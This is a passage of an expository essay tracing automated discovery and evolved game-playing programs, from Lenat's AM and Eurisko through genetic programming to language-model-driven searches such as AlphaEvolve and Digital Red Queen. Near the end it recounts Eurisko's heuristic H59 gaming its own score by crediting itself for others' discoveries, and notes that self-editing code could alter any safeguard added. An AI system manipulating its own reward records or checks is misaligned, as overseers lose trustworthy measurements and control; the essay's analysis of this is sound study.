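| Three-dimensional chips | A simple device that computes two logical functions at once | A few useful ones, such as alternating the direction of wires between layers |
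| Set and number theory | About 200 interesting concepts out of 1,000 | 11 valuable ones, but no powerful ones specific to either field |
| Lisp programming | A flaw in a standard function and occasional speed-ups | A few sound ones |
| Simulated evolution | Animals with several matching changes, such as thicker and whiter fur | Rules about which traits should change together |
| Go | Weak play | Go versions of general strategies |

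In chip design, Eurisko first worked with regions of semiconducting material and electric fields. It quickly reinvented well-known components, including a standard transistor, because their descriptions were short in the language it used. James Gibbons, the Stanford engineer advising the project, decided that this level was too detailed, and the team switched to describing the paths along which current flows. Heuristics that favoured symmetry then led almost immediately to the two-function device. Much of this success came from a person recognising that the representation was wrong and changing it.

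In mathematics, Eurisko started with about 200 concepts and 50 heuristics that covered most of AM's 243. It considered another 1,000 concepts in about 500 hours, and a fifth of them were interesting. One of its better heuristics, useful well beyond number theory, was to look for a fast way of computing an inverse function before using it even once. It derived this after multiplying numbers proved quick but finding every factorisation of a number proved slow. Lenat suggests that Eurisko didn't find more because centuries of work had left little for a shallow search to discover, or because he had organised the mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

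In Lisp programming, most of Eurisko's edits caused errors. Lisp's EQ tests whether two things are the same object, while EQUAL tests whether they have the same contents, so two separate copies of a list are EQUAL but not EQ. Eurisko found that EQ was a faster special case of EQUAL and began substituting it for EQUAL in its own code. This occasionally helped but usually introduced bugs. Eurisko also found that EQUAL ran faster with an EQ test in front, which exposed a flaw in that version of Lisp. It succeeded in this domain only with functions that Lenat had already divided into slots.

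The Go experiment is the most direct evidence on transfer between games. Lenat's group gave Eurisko general strategic ideas such as the feint, the pin and the trap. A programmer who did not know the rules of Go had taken them from chess and bridge. Eurisko found versions of these ideas that applied to Go, but they weren't enough for good play.

### What makes a domain suitable

Lenat concluded that automated discovery works best in domains that meet these conditions:

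- People have explored the domain very little, so a fairly shallow search can still find something new.
- The program can test its ideas itself, by simulation or formal calculation.
- There are too many possibilities to check by hand, but good ones are not hopelessly rare. About one in 500 plausible chip devices was interesting. One in a billion would have been too few, and one in five would have made an AI program unnecessary.
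- The domain has many kinds of objects and operations, related to each other in hierarchies.
- There are many rules of thumb for suggesting, rejecting and judging candidates, and no algorithm that does all three.
- The language suits the objects it describes, so that standard edits usually produce meaningful variants.

A simulator also limits what a program can discover. In Lenat's example, a program that experiments in a simulation of Newtonian physics might rediscover Newton's laws but would never find Einstein's.

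The fleet game and chip design met these conditions best, and they were also Eurisko's best domains. Lenat calls this argument "admittedly circular", because he had derived the conditions from the same successes and failures. Computing time may explain the difference instead. The fleets took 1,300 hours and the chip work about ten times that, while the mathematical results took about 500 hours. A fair test would have applied the conditions to new domains before running the program, then given each domain equal computing time.

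Whether a domain is unexplored also affects what counts as success. In a new field, a fairly simple rule can be a discovery, whereas in number theory somebody has probably already published a rule that simple. Eurisko's poor record in mathematics may therefore partly reflect a higher standard for success.

### The dispute over AM

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) objected that AM's methods were obscure, however impressive its results. Lenat had described the control system as a simple loop that took the top task from an agenda. But some of the heuristics were built into the control code, and the published rules relied on undefined terms such as "structurally similar". One rule raised the priority of anything the user had recently mentioned. Some of AM's discoveries could therefore have come from procedures Lenat had not described, or from his hints.

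In the next article in the same issue, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown gave a different view of AM. They set out the argument about representation, which they had already presented in a short conference version (Lenat and Brown, 1983). They conceded that any program producing enough short Lisp programs would produce some that an observer could interpret as sophisticated mathematics. They found this interesting in itself, and suggested looking for other languages in which short random expressions are often useful. This helps explain why AM could work at all, but it doesn't answer the complaint that readers could not tell from the published description what the program did.

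*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1986) describes Cyrano, a reimplementation of Eurisko whose prototype reproduced about half of AM's reported results. This is good evidence that AM's methods could produce much of what Lenat had claimed. Haase accepts that the match between Lisp and mathematics mattered, but thinks it is only part of the explanation. Multiplication was only one edit away from AM's starting concepts, and finding a number's divisors only five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have reached both. Haase thinks AM's important achievement was defining numbers and primes, which gave later steps something new to work on.

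AM reached numbers through a heuristic called CANONIZE. AM already had a test for whether two lists were equal, and had generalised it into a test for whether they were the same length. CANONIZE looked for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same length became equal. The solution was to replace every element with the symbol T:

- (cat, dog, fish) becomes (T, T, T).
- (7, 7, 2) also becomes (T, T, T).

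Only the list's length remains, so a list of three Ts can represent the number three, and joining two such lists adds their numbers. Lenat, not AM, named the new concept "Numbers".

Haase (1987), in a working paper also titled *Discovery Systems*, points out that CANONIZE worked only once. It could recognise a few simple changes to lists, such as reordering or deleting elements, and could do nothing further with a row of identical Ts. By contrast, AM's heuristic for studying the overlap between two classes produces another class, to which the heuristic can be applied again. Haase concludes that discovery stalls when a program can't use its new concepts to make further discoveries. On this account, shortening AM's definitions would not have been enough. Haase designed a new version of Cyrano to avoid the problem, but in 1987 it had not progressed far enough to test the idea.

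In *Lenat's AM program*, Dietterich (1987) complains that Lenat had given three explanations for AM's success and failure without rigorously testing any of them. Lenat first credited the heuristics, then the match between Lisp and mathematics, and finally the amount of general knowledge in the machine. Dietterich calls AM a "methodological failure" of AI because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to establish why it worked.

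Dietterich hypothesises that AM's operations for creating concepts happened to generate a space full of interesting mathematics. If so, neither the heuristics nor the Lisp definitions mattered much. He says that AM very rarely edited definitions, which contradicts Lenat's account. He also cites Wei-Min Shen, who applied a set of operations by brute force and obtained addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and much else without altering the internal form of any concept.

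Shen's result shows that rediscovering arithmetic did not require editing Lisp, but it leaves open how much AM itself relied on such edits. Someone could investigate this by running AM's recovered source code and counting how many of its discoveries came from edited definitions.

Brute force would also probably not remain feasible for long. Suppose a program starts with 100 concepts and can combine any two. It can make 10,000 combinations in the first round. If it keeps them all, the next round has about 100 million and the one after that about 10^16. Haase makes the same general point, that one round is manageable but the number of possibilities explodes over successive rounds. Heuristics may therefore matter mainly for choosing which concepts to keep.

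### Why Lenat turned to Cyc

Adapting Eurisko to a new domain took a lot of typing. The 146 units for Traveller averaged about half a page each, or about 73 pages for one game. Lenat wanted a unit for every function in Eurisko's own code, but managed only about half.

In 1984 Lenat began Cyc, a project to enter into a computer the general knowledge that people take for granted. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) argues that two problems were holding back large AI programs: they failed in situations their builders hadn't foreseen, and adding knowledge took too much human work. It says that decades of work on machine learning, automatic programming and language understanding, including AM and Eurisko, had run into difficulty "scaling up" because the programs lacked knowledge about the real world.

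Cyc was meant to make later additions easier by supplying good material to edit. Lenat had already made Eurisko's energy gun by copying and altering the unit for a nuclear missile. In a much larger knowledge base, a person would be more likely to find something close to what they needed, and Cyc could make some of the changes by analogy. Lenat and colleagues give the example of medicine as warfare, in which bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons. If Cyc contained a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy, it could suggest a medical counterpart and make most of the substitutions. Such an edit uses knowledge of both subjects, whereas AM's replacement of "set" with "list" used very little knowledge.

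Building the initial stock was slow, partly because ordinary statements are ambiguous. "Grebes have small wings" could mean small compared with a metre rule, other water birds' wings, or the rest of the bird. Lenat and colleagues distinguish six such meanings and give each its own kind of slot.

By 1987, Lenat had come to see knowledge as the main limit on AM and Eurisko. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) wrote that such programs needed "a massive fraction of consensus reality", the facts everyone is assumed to know. One of their examples of the power of knowledge is Dendral, a program that works out the structure of molecules. For one compound, the basic limits of geometry left nearly 43 million possible structures. Adding several kinds of chemical knowledge cut this to about a million, and rules for interpreting one more type of measurement left one structure.

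Dendral shows how much specialist knowledge can narrow a search, but it provides little evidence about whether Eurisko needed common sense. Dietterich objects that AM had succeeded without general knowledge. Eurisko's fleets also cast doubt on the need for common sense, because Lenat believed the program's lack of common-sense ideas about warships had helped.

A 1995 overview, also titled *CYC*, reported that Cyc had taken 100 person-years of work and contained about 100,000 concepts and a million handwritten statements. That is roughly 10,000 statements per person per year, or 40 per working day. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described Cyc as ready for use after 31 years.

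### Functions and inputs in genetic programming

Genetic programming also depends on how often its edits produce useful programs. Koza's protected division ensures that every formula runs, which prevents the kind of crash that Eurisko's Lisp edits caused. But a formula that runs may still play terribly, and how often an edit improves it depends largely on the functions and inputs that people supply.

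In Shichel and Sipper's best race driver, a single division of two inputs, the clear road ahead and the speed, produced a very useful new quantity. The search could not have found this formula without the handwritten input for the clear road.

Even with the right inputs, two programs that play identically can respond very differently to edits. Suppose the leaping pursuer receives the quarry's current cell *x* and its previous cell *p* instead of its speed. The speed is then *x* − *p*, and the correct formula for a two-tick leap can be written as *x* + 2(*x* − *p*) or as 3*x* − 2*p*. Now the rules change so the leap takes three ticks. The table shows the catches in the same five cases as before.

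| Program | Edits made | Catches after the rule change |
|---|---|---|
| x + 2(x − p) | None | 1 |
| x + 3(x − p) | One | 5 |
| 3x − 2p | None | 1 |
| 4x − 2p | One | 0 |
| 3x − 3p | One | 1 |
| 4x − 3p | Two | 5 |

Suppose a mutation replaces one randomly chosen constant with a random whole number from 1 to 10. The program *x* + 2(*x* − *p*) has a one in ten chance of becoming correct in a single step. The program 3*x* − 2*p* needs two particular changes. Its only intermediate form that does no worse than the old program is 3*x* − 3*p*, so the chance of becoming correct by that route in two steps is 1/20 × 1/20, or one in 400. Before the rule change, both programs had perfect scores on every possible test, so selection did not favour the one that would be easier to adapt.

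Evidence from real games is less clear. Sipper's chess group changed both its inputs and functions over several rounds, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Kelly's Atari experiments provide a clearer comparison. He kept the screen and scoring the same but stopped programs from pointing to other teams, and no run then produced a multi-game player.

### Bloat

Evolved programs often grow without playing any better, which researchers call bloat. Much of the added code has no effect, such as a long branch of a formula that is multiplied by zero. Later edits inside such a branch don't change how the program plays.

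Suppose a program has 5 parts that affect its play, and each mutation alters one part at random. Of the mutations to these parts, 80% make the program worse and 5% make it better. Another program plays identically but also has 95 parts that do nothing.

| | 5 working parts | 5 working parts and 95 idle ones |
|---|---|---|
| Mutations that affect a working part | 100% | 5% |
| Offspring that play worse | 80% | 4% |
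| Offspring that play better | 5% | 0.25% |
| Average number of offspring per improvement | 20 | 400 |

The padded program needs twenty times as many offspring as the short program for each improvement, but 96% of its offspring play at least as well as it does, compared with 20% for the short program. One common explanation of bloat is that padded programs can spread once improvements have become rare, because their offspring are less likely to be damaged.

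AM's long definitions were a different problem from bloat. They were long because AM had built them from earlier concepts. Edits to them usually produced something useless, whereas edits to a bloated program usually change nothing. A size limit can reduce padding, but it would not have helped AM express a complicated concept briefly.

Idle code can also be useful if its size is limited, as with the unconnected nodes in Wilson and colleagues' Atari programs. Those programs had a fixed length, so the idle part couldn't grow indefinitely.

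Kelly's tangled program graphs had no such fixed length. They could grow without any visible benefit, as with the 403-team champion that never scored a point.

These graphs do limit the damage from growth, because mutation alters only the root team. A new root can therefore reuse a large, working structure without exposing its parts to further edits. Lenat wanted something similar for AM when he proposed replacing its long definitions with short expressions in a new vocabulary.

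## Game programs evolved with language models

Crossover and mutation change code blindly, so people have to design a language in which blind changes are often useful. A large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, including much program code, makes better-informed changes. It can edit an ordinary Python program, and many of its edits at least run. Several groups have therefore used language models to make the changes when evolving game programs.

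### The loop with a language model inside

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is a typical example of the current method. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, applied it to algorithms for multi-player games. Their loop has five steps:

1. AlphaEvolve starts an archive with a standard program written by people.
2. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring programs with high scores.
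3. It sends the parent's code to a language model, with an instruction to change the code so that it scores better.
4. It runs the changed program on a few games and scores the result.
5. If the program works, it joins the archive, and the loop returns to step 2.

Other groups vary this loop. Eberhardinger, Goodman and colleagues (2024), in *From Code to Play*, keep only the best program so far and put its code, its score and details of how it played into the next prompt. The search in *Digital Red Queen* keeps many different programs but shows the model only one at a time, without its score. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *CodeClash*, leave out the archive and selection and let each model edit its own program between matches.

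| | Eberhardinger and colleagues | *Digital Red Queen* | Yang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model writes | Players, position-scoring functions, maze generators | Programs for the game Core War | Players for six games | Parts of an algorithm that computes strategies |
| Programs kept | The best so far | The best of each behavioural type | The current one | A growing archive |
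| What the model receives | The best program and its score | One program | Its own code and match logs | One program |
| Test outside selection | A tournament between different models' programs | 317 human-written programs | Human-written programs in two games | 14 further games |

The framework now includes a language model, which brings a lot of knowledge from the programs and strategy advice other people wrote. Given a one-sentence description of the invented leaping game, a current model would almost certainly write *x* + 2*v* at its first attempt, leaving nothing for the search to do. The claim that people supplied only the framework is therefore much weaker here than it was for Koza's pursuers.

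The prompts also usually explain the rules of the game in words, whereas Koza's programs never received the rules. One task in *From Code to Play* was to fly a spaceship to a target and stop there. The prompt recommended methods for searching ahead and suggested rewarding positions in which the ship faced the target. To judge how much the evolutionary search contributed to a result, one would compare the final program with the model's first attempt, or with the best of an equal number of independent attempts.

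### Early results: From Code to Play

In *From Code to Play*, which first appeared in December 2024, Eberhardinger and colleagues tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 29 tasks. For each task, they ran ten separate searches of ten iterations, and a model had up to three attempts per iteration to produce working code. In the Python tasks, 60% to 63% of iterations produced a program that ran and scored above zero.

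Five of the tasks were miniature Atari games on a 10 × 10 grid. The programs received the name of the object in each square, such as "ball" or "brick", which is much easier to use than the raw screens given to Kelly's and Wilson's programs. In Breakout, the best program simulated the ball's flight until it reached the paddle's row, and it outscored every baseline published with the miniature games. In Seaquest, where a submarine must rescue divers while shooting enemies, the best program scored 5.7, and no language model's programs averaged more than 1.6.

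None of the 11 models solved the spaceship task. Their programs usually reached the target but failed to stop, and none stopped close enough in more than two of the five test flights. In Baba Is You, a puzzle game where players can change the rules by pushing words around, the best model solved eight of ten levels, and no model solved the other two. The programs mostly handled existing rules but often failed when a level required them to create or break one.

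The remaining 12 tasks were tabletop games, including Hearts, poker and Connect 4. For these, the model wrote a function that scored positions, and a handwritten search used it to choose moves. Eberhardinger and colleagues found no clear pattern of improvement over the ten iterations. The first function a model wrote was the best as often as a later one was, so much of the evolution amounted to sampling repeatedly from the model.

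When the search ran for 1,000 iterations instead of ten, the open model Llama 3.1 nearly doubled its score in Asterix but did not improve in Freeway. Scores varied so much between searches that the researchers recommend restarting the search several times rather than doing one long run.

These results show little about generalisation, because Eberhardinger and colleagues held back no levels or games for testing. In Baba Is You, each program played only the level it was written for, so a program that just listed the right moves, fewer than 20 in every case, would have received full marks.

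In the tabletop games, the best programs from the different models faced new opponents at the end, when they played each other in a tournament of 25,000 games per task. The tournament ranked the programs but did not measure how much weaker each one played against unfamiliar opponents. The winners beat the standard opponent in ten of the 12 games and matched it in the other two, but that opponent had also been used to select programs.

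### Core War against unseen human programs

*Digital Red Queen* offers a much better test with Core War, a 1984 game in which short programs called warriors compete. They share a circular memory of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction, and the simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. Nothing separates code from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's code. If one of the opponent's processes then executes an instruction called DAT, that process stops. The last warrior running wins. Some warriors scatter DATs through the memory, some copy themselves, and others search for their opponent before attacking.

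A small edit to a warrior can reverse the result of a battle, which makes random mutation inefficient. Earlier researchers had evolved good warriors with genetic programming, but mostly for much smaller memories. *Digital Red Queen* used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model, after larger models did not perform significantly better in preliminary tests. The paper argues that the model's knowledge makes the search practical, but it reports no run with random mutation for comparison.

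Fitness rewards both surviving and eliminating opponents. A battle lasts up to 80,000 steps, and in a duel two points are spread evenly over those steps. The warriors still running at each step split that step's share. If one dies after 20,000 steps, it has earned 0.25 points. The survivor has also earned 0.25 by then and collects another 1.5 over the remaining 60,000 steps, for a total of 1.75. A warrior's fitness is its average score over 20 battles with random starting positions.

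The search keeps its warriors in a grid, sorted by how many processes they start and how much memory they use. A new warrior replaces an old one only if it lands in the same cell and scores better. A warrior that starts one process therefore never competes for its place with one that starts a thousand, and it may later lead to a better one. When the team put all the warriors in a single cell, so that only the best one survived, the search did worse, especially in later rounds.

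In the first experiment, the team took 294 human-written warriors and ran a separate search of 1,000 iterations against each.

| Warriors tested | Share of the 294 human warriors |
|---|---|
| One unaided attempt by the model, on average | Beat 1.7% |
| Eight attempts, counting a win by any of them | Beat 22.1% |
| All the evolved warriors, counting a win by any of them | Beat 89.1%, beat or tied 96.3% |
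| One evolved warrior, on average | Beat or tied 27.9% |

The relevant figure for generalisation is the 27.9%, not the 96.3%, because every human warrior counted in the 96.3% had a search devoted to beating it. A warrior evolved against one opponent usually loses to the others. Early Robocode tanks that evolved against a single enemy had the same weakness.

In the second experiment, a new warrior first evolved against one human-written warrior. Each round's champion then joined the opponents that the next warrior had to beat. The team ran this process from 96 different human-written starting warriors and tested the champions one-to-one against 317 human-written warriors.

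On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied a larger share of the human-written warriors. One of the strong warriors the team presents beat 254 of the 317 (80.13%), tied 14 and lost to 49, so it beat or tied 84.54%. Nearly all the opponents it had faced in selection were evolved, so its skill carried over from machine-written opponents to human-written ones. The starting warrior may be among the 317, but a single opponent changes the score by only 0.3 percentage points.

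This is strong evidence that an evolved program can cope with opponents it has never faced. The cause of the improvement is less certain. The average also rose in runs where each new warrior faced only the previous champion, so a growing list of opponents was not essential. Later champions also benefited from more total search, because each round could start from all the earlier champions. Spending the same number of iterations on a single fixed opponent would have helped separate the effect of new opponents from that of extra search.

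Champions from different runs also became more alike in which human-written warriors they beat, although their code remained as varied as before. The team compares this to mammals and insects evolving eyes independently. The effect is weak, however, and shows up only across many runs. Part of it may also follow from high win rates alone, because two warriors that each beat 80% of the same set of opponents must get the same result against at least 60% of them.

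All of these tests kept the memory size, the instruction set and the limit of 100 instructions per warrior unchanged, so they covered new opponents but not new rules. The search also found faults in the simulator. Some warriors made numbers grow exponentially to enormous sizes, and the researchers had to add code to deal with them. This was somewhat like the tic-tac-toe network that crashed its opponents with distant moves.

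### CodeClash: edits without selection

In *CodeClash*, each model maintains a program throughout a 15-round tournament. Before each round, the model has up to 30 turns to read the logs of earlier matches, run tests and edit its code. The programs then play each other. Yang and colleagues ran 1,680 tournaments between eight models in six games, including Core War, poker and Robocode. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, winning 69.9% of its tournaments.

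In this set-up, a bad edit stays unless the model notices the problem and reverses it. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the edits, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators in about 90% of cases. For every model outside the Claude Sonnet family, more than 65% of rounds contained edits that no log or test result supported. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only about 20%. In an evolutionary search, a handwritten loop tests every edit, so an unfounded edit wastes only one evaluation.

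The models also seemed poor at recovering from defeats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all its rounds but fewer than a third of those that followed a loss. Yang and colleagues think this shows that models fail to rethink their strategies. But most losses come against stronger opponents, and the next round is against the same opponent, so the win rate would drop sharply after a loss even if the models adapted quite well.

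Human-written opponents provide a clearer standard. Yang and colleagues ranked 58 human programs for the game RobotRumble and 264 for Core War. Each model started with the code of the weakest human program and faced the others in order of strength. It played seven rounds against each opponent and could edit its code before every round. No model reached the end of either list. Most runs ended because the model failed to win the required final round against an opponent, though it had not lost a majority of the rounds.

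This *CodeClash* result is hard to compare with *Digital Red Queen*, where a small model combined with selection produced a warrior that beat four-fifths of its human opponents. One strong opponent is enough to end a climb up the *CodeClash* list, while the *Digital Red Queen* warrior could lose to 49 opponents and still score well. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that systematic testing matters more than a powerful model. All eight *CodeClash* models also date from 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what the newest ones could do.

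### Evolving the solver instead of the player

Li and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to evolve algorithms that work out how to play, which they could then apply to new games. They started from counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard method for games with hidden information, such as poker. CFR plays against itself many times and records its regret for each action, meaning how much better it would have done by choosing that action. It then plays the actions with positive regret in proportion to their totals, so totals of 6, 2 and −4 give probabilities of 75%, 25% and 0%. Its final strategy is an average of the strategies it used along the way.

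The score is exploitability, which is how much a player could gain on average by switching to the best possible reply while the other players keep their strategies. At an equilibrium nobody can gain by switching, so exploitability is zero.

AlphaEvolve could rewrite how the algorithm adds up regrets, turns them into a strategy, and averages the strategies. Li and colleagues selected candidates on four small games, including two kinds of simplified poker, and tested on 14 others. Many of the test games were larger versions of the selection games, such as Liar's Dice with six-sided dice instead of five-sided ones, but Blotto and Battleship belonged to new families. The evolved algorithm, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability in 15 of the 18 games and ranked in the top three in the rest.

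Li and colleagues then removed parts of VAD-CFR to find out which mattered. The table shows the typical exploitability after each change as a multiple of the original, calculated from their logarithmic scores. Higher numbers are worse.

| Change to VAD-CFR | Selection games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tracking of how much regrets fluctuate | 7.0 | 1.07 |
| Remove the boost to the latest regrets | 9.0 | 1.6 |
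| Remove the 500-iteration wait before averaging | 180,000 | 100 |
| Keep only three core parts (WOP-CFR) | 6.3 | 0.76 |

Tracking fluctuations helped a lot in the games used for selection but hardly at all elsewhere. Most of its benefit was therefore part of *q*, the points from peculiarities of the selection cases. WOP-CFR, a version simplified by people, did much worse than the original on the selection games but had 24% lower exploitability on the held-out ones. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern, with smaller differences, when they evolved another kind of game-solving algorithm. They conclude that the method works best when a model proposes ideas and people decide which to keep.

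WOP-CFR's advantage is probably a little overstated. The researchers used results on the held-out games to help decide which parts to keep, so those games were no longer strictly held out when they tested the simplified version. They also describe only one run of AlphaEvolve, and another run might have found different core parts.

The 500-iteration wait may be specialised to the length of the test runs. Li and colleagues measured every algorithm after 1,000 iterations, including on the held-out games. Early strategies are poor, so it makes sense to leave the first half of a run out of the average when the run's length is fixed in advance. But an algorithm stopped after 400 iterations would not yet have started averaging. Testing different run lengths would show how much this matters.

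VAD-CFR's evolved code stays the same from game to game but computes a new strategy for each one. This avoids the main weakness of the Atari specialists, whose programs each contained behaviour for one game. However, the algorithm needs a complete description of the game's rules, and the tests measured exploitability exactly, which limited them to games with fewer than 350,000 distinct situations a player could face.

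### What the model may have seen before

A language model's training data may include the rules of a game, advice on playing it, and programs that play it well. If the model already learned a good strategy from this data, the search deserves less credit for finding it. The data may also include the human-written programs used as test opponents, in which case those opponents are not entirely new, even though the search never used them.

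In Core War, the model could have copied from its training data or its prompt, because the 317 human warriors came from public code repositories and the prompt included several classic programs as examples. The nearest thing to a control is the model's success rate without search. GPT-4.1 mini's first attempts beat 1.7% of the human warriors, and they should have beaten far more if it could reproduce strong warriors from memory. The researchers also believe that Redcode, the language of Core War, is rare in training data. This evidence makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the model could still have contributed remembered fragments over hundreds of edits. Comparing the evolved code with public warriors, or changing the instruction set before the search, would be a stronger check.

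Eberhardinger and colleagues' tabletop games were a partial control because they used a specialised Java library that was probably absent from the training data. The share of iterations that produced working code ranged from 67% in tic-tac-toe down to 13% in the card game Dominion. Models kept calling functions that did not exist. To count the cards in a deck, for example, many wrote `size()` or `length()` although the prompt gave the correct name, `getSize()`, apparently reproducing patterns from more common code. However, these tasks also used a different programming language and more complicated games than the Python ones, and the models had presumably encountered the rules of poker and Hearts many times. The drop therefore shows that unfamiliar software causes trouble, but not how the models would cope with an unfamiliar game.

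With AlphaEvolve, the concern is more about how much credit it deserves than about copied opponents. People had already published many improvements to CFR, and the three core parts of WOP-CFR build on ideas from that literature. One, for example, treats positive and negative regrets differently, as the earlier Discounted CFR did, although AlphaEvolve took this idea further than people had. The model's training data probably included much of this work, so the result looks more like a productive recombination of known ideas than a discovery from a bare framework.

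### General-purpose models on unfamiliar games

The most direct way to rule out prior exposure is to invent new games. *ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, does this, but it tests models that play the games themselves rather than programs evolved in advance. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes plans for hundreds of "never-before-seen" interactive environments. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player receives no instructions or objective and has to work out what the game is about by acting.

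According to *Schema* (2026), each game appears as a 64 × 64 grid, and successive levels combine its mechanics in harder ways. Only 25 of the games are public. The organisers keep 55 for their own evaluations and another 55 for a competition.

The score compares how many actions the player takes with how many people take when playing for the first time. Each completed level earns the human count divided by the player's, squared and capped at 1.15, and later levels count for more. Suppose a game has four levels, weighted 1, 2, 3 and 4. A player completes the first three, matching the human count on levels 1 and 3 but using twice as many actions on level 2. It scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 10, or 45%. A player that tries everything at random would therefore score very little even if it eventually won.

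Kelly's Atari specialists were fixed programs that could not learn new rules, whereas a general-purpose model can reason about each new game while playing it. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore measures how efficiently a player learns, while the Core War tests measured what a finished program could do.

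## Programs that modify themselves

Most of the players described so far stopped changing when their evolution ended. Shichel and Sipper's best race driver, for example, uses the same two formulas on its last lap as on its first. If conditions change permanently, a person has to notice and run the search again. A program that could change itself might adapt without that help, as long as its changes did more good than harm.

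Such a program can change different parts of the system:

- its own instructions, or the data they work with, while it runs
- the variation operators that produce its offspring
- all the software it consists of, including the code that decides what to try next

Eurisko had access to all of these. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding agent that edits its own software, has similar freedom, but its results are for programming tasks, not games.

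### The heuristic that took the credit

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat and his colleagues couldn't see at first why it rated so highly. When they monitored it, they found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable conjecture.

Suppose ten heuristics each produce two valuable conjectures. Each gets credit for two, while H59 gets credit for all twenty despite producing none. The false score also affected what Eurisko did next, because the program gave priority to heuristics with a higher Worth when other factors were equal.

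H59 exploited a loophole in the score, as the Q\*bert player did. The Q\*bert player relied on a fault in a game it couldn't alter, but H59 could write directly to the records that determined its Worth. An evolved race driver can't do this, because the simulator measures its lap time and the driver's functions can't change the result.

Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent, because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard he added. He eventually created a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify, which in effect returned part of Eurisko to the handwritten framework. Locking the code can't have been enough, because H59 had only written a name in a slot. The protected code presumably also had to check which heuristics were entitled to credit.

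Another heuristic, which arose during what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and Eurisko should eliminate them. It was itself machine-made, and luckily it was among the first that Eurisko eliminated, which ended the problem. In a random order, Eurisko would on average have eliminated half of the others first.

A rule that calls for its own deletion looks like a paradox. Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* that such apparent paradoxes are resolved when they unfold over time as a process. Their argument fits this case well, because the damage depended entirely on the order of the deletions.

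### Which of Eurisko's edits worked

Eurisko's edits to its own control loops always caused bugs. Lenat attributed this to the program's poor command of programming and of models of learning.

Storing the loops as units was still useful because it let Eurisko read its control code, although Eurisko did not benefit from changing that code. It could report to a user what a running function was for and how long it usually took. It could also use its records of normal running times to flag a possible endless loop. It detected new heuristics whose supposedly quick relevance test took longer than the more careful one, a fault that occurred many times.

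Access to ordinary Lisp functions was dangerous too. Eurisko worked out the concept of an atom, Lisp's indivisible unit of data. It could then overwrite information that Lisp stores with each atom and destroy the environment it was running in, which Lenat found hard to prevent. Eurisko also discovered that it could save time by joining lists with NCONC, which alters the original list, instead of APPEND, which makes a copy. This causes errors if other code still needs the original. Eurisko then defined a class of fast but dangerous functions, which Lenat thought was a useful concept for a programmer.

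Lenat describes large programs as being in "a kind of unstable equilibrium", where almost any random change produces an error. Errors accumulate if a program edits its only copy. If each edit has a 1% chance of breaking the program and nobody tests the results, the program has a 37% chance of still working after 100 edits (0.99^100) and less than a 1% chance after 500. Genetic programming's edits are harmful far more often than this, but it makes them to copies, so the parent program is unchanged.

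Eurisko had more success when it reorganised its own data. During one run it split the agenda for games in two, one part for the Traveller fleets and one for everything else. Several days later, when it had few Traveller tasks left, it merged the two parts again.

A similar change helped when Lenat's group moved on to chip design. Every device had a slot called Parts, which had previously held only a few entries and now held dozens or even hundreds. One heuristic was to consider dividing any slot that had three times as many entries as the average. Another provided ways to divide it, such as by the format of the entries. Eurisko replaced Parts with separate slots for gates, doped regions, wires and so on, and could then adapt its existing heuristics to the new slots.

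Here Eurisko modified itself in response to a change of domain. This happened rarely, but Lenat considers it one of the most important things Eurisko could do in the long run. He reports no run in which Eurisko had to design chips with the old slots, so the size of the benefit is unknown. These edits were probably safer than edits to the control code because each slot had its own unit specifying what kind of entries it could hold.

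### A program that grows as it runs

Self-modifying Cartesian genetic programming allows a much narrower kind of change. Miller developed the method with Simon Harding and Wolfgang Banzhaf, and describes it in *Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2014). As in ordinary Cartesian genetic programming, a program is a set of connected nodes, each applying a function to the results of earlier nodes. In the self-modifying version, some of the functions can change the program itself by moving, duplicating or deleting nodes, or by changing a node's function or connections.

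The program changes in stages:

1. The computer copies the evolved program and runs the copy. The original stays intact.
2. When the run reaches an active self-modifying node, the computer adds its instruction to a "To Do" list, provided the list isn't full. In some versions, it does this only if the node's first input is larger than its second.
3. At the end of the run, the computer carries out the instructions on the list. The result is a new program, which it runs next.

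Connections are relative, so a node takes its input from "two nodes back", for example, instead of from "node 7". A group of nodes can therefore keep working when the program copies it elsewhere.

The following invented and slightly simplified program checks whether a row of bits has an odd number of ones. XOR returns 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise.

| Node | Function | What it does |
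|---|---|---|
| 1 | INPUT | Reads the next bit |
| 2 | DUPLICATE | Passes on the value one node back, and puts "copy nodes 3 and 4, and insert the copy after node 4" on the list |
| 3 | INPUT | Reads the next bit |
| 4 | XOR | Compares the values one and two nodes back |

On the first run, the bits are 1 and 0. Node 1 reads the 1, node 2 passes it on, node 3 reads the 0, and node 4 returns 1 because the two values differ. The number of ones is odd, so the answer is correct. The computer then carries out the copying instruction, which adds another INPUT and another XOR.

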